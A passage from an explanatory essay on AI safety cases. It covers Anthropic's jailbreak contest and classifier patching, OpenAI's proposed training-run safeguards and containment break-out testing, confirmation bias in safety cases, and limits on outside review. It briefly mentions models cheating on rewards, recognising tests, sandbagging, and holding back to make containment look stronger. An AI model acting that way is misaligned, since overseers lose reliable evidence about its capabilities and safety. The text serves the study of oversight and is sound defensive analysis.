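The evidence from attacks is the strongest part. In the public contest, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Their answers were mostly less detailed than an unprotected model's, though Anthropic says this is probably because people moved on once they had a passing score.

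Anthropic acknowledges that it deployed different classifiers from these. The production versions are smaller and meant to block fewer legitimate requests, so they may be easier to bypass.

The report gives results for the release candidate on reused attacks, which were collected against an early version. The candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. As the Gemini tests showed, a high score against old attacks is weak evidence of how well a system will block new ones. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme and other red-teaming, which found several jailbreaks, and it says it has a fix for each.

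Anthropic's test of patching was better designed. The company split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and tested it on the later ones. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. On one set of advanced science questions, the share of requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour, although deploying it could take days.

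The report also makes a prediction that outsiders could partly check. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over 90 days, that could still be 9 to 18 days. Limited availability alone doesn't stop a patient attacker, who could save up dozens of questions for those days. Anthropic is also confident because jailbreaks usually make the answers worse and non-experts probably need continuing advice as they work.

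A related weakness is that the bounty's top reward was $26,000, less than the $30,000 the novice in the earlier example could spend. Anthropic planned to watch black markets and consider raising the rewards if jailbreaks proved to be worth more.

Anthropic acknowledges that its case claims less protection when a small amount of help is enough to cause harm, and that its measures aren't designed to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal. It also measures added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. This is stricter than comparing the model with current tools, because competitors' later releases don't make the added risk look smaller.

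The decision rule is the weakest part. Anthropic's policy required safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company judged that it couldn't set a reliable numerical target, so it interpreted the requirement as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to misuse. A reviewer can agree that 50 hours is a significant obstacle but can't tell whether 20 hours would have been enough.

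Anthropic's later reports differ from its earlier ones more in their subject and the amount of outside scrutiny than in their decision rule. Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm by the model itself, and METR reviewed both this report and an earlier pilot. For misuse, Anthropic later proposed a framework for describing the severity of a jailbreak, because developers and governments had not agreed on one. A shared framework could make it easier to check whether a jailbreak is "highly effective".

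### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require a safety argument much earlier, before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI divides its guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

The Indian Express reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set a threshold above which such recognition blocks a run. They should use models from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and be able to pause a run before it causes harm.

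OpenAI's proposed operational practices address some of the organisational gaps that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's case. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

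Several vetoes are better than one, but like other layers of protection, they can fail together. The managers would all read the same document, so they could easily all miss a hazard it omits. They also work for the same company, and their performance reviews could motivate them either to prevent incidents or to play them down.

By November, OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment and reach the internet. This is a direct search for reasons to doubt the containment, although a model that held back would make the containment look stronger than it is.

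In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought implementing it fully would be a very large improvement. Outsiders can't judge that until they can examine a completed case.

### Confirmation bias

Safety engineers have argued about the weaknesses of safety cases for years. Writing a safety case means setting out to show that a system is safe, and Nancy Leveson of MIT, a well-known critic, warned that people who do this will look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away the rest.

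The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and much of their work had become a paperwork exercise.

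One safeguard is to have independent people challenge the safety case. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, began by trying to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. But independence isn't enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer also needs expertise, time and permission to give an unwelcome answer.

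Another reply is to record the counterarguments in the case itself, which makes them harder to hide but doesn't answer them. DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 counterarguments on the reviewers' list, which included possible sandbagging and the small number of people used for comparison. DeepMind said its case would hold in the near future despite these problems, but it didn't estimate the risk from each or explain why that risk was acceptable.

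A reviewer who sets out to find danger can be biased too. With enough time, a hostile reader could find an unanswered objection to almost any safety case. Some of the faults Barrett and colleagues list break the conventions of their own method, which matters less than a false premise. The company and its reviewer can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would satisfy each side. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that harsh public reviews may also discourage companies from publishing their safety cases.

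### What outside reviewers can and cannot see

DeepMind published its argument and released its evaluations, so outsiders could examine the tests closely, but not the oversight that the argument relied on. Anthropic's public report is redacted. The details of its threat models are internal, as is its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms. OpenAI could also redact METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

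Outsiders can't check some of the figures that developers publish. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports on a later OpenAI proposal that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published scores for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. If a developer's own measurements determine when it needs a safety case, reviewers have to check those measurements as well.

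Barrett and colleagues want trusted reviewers to be able to run the evaluations themselves, read transcripts, watch the monitors operate, and change the prompts or deployment conditions. If a developer can't allow this, they want it to provide representative logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the safeguards were switched on. If the developer withholds evidence, they want it to at least disclose that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Anthropic's report does some of this by naming several of the documents it withholds.

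Reviewers also need time. DeepMind expected its case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months, and the outside review took three. Even a review started on the day of publication would have left only a month to use the findings. The company in the example could avoid this by showing reviewers its claims and test plans before the red team starts, so the reviewers have only the results left to examine when the release decision is due.
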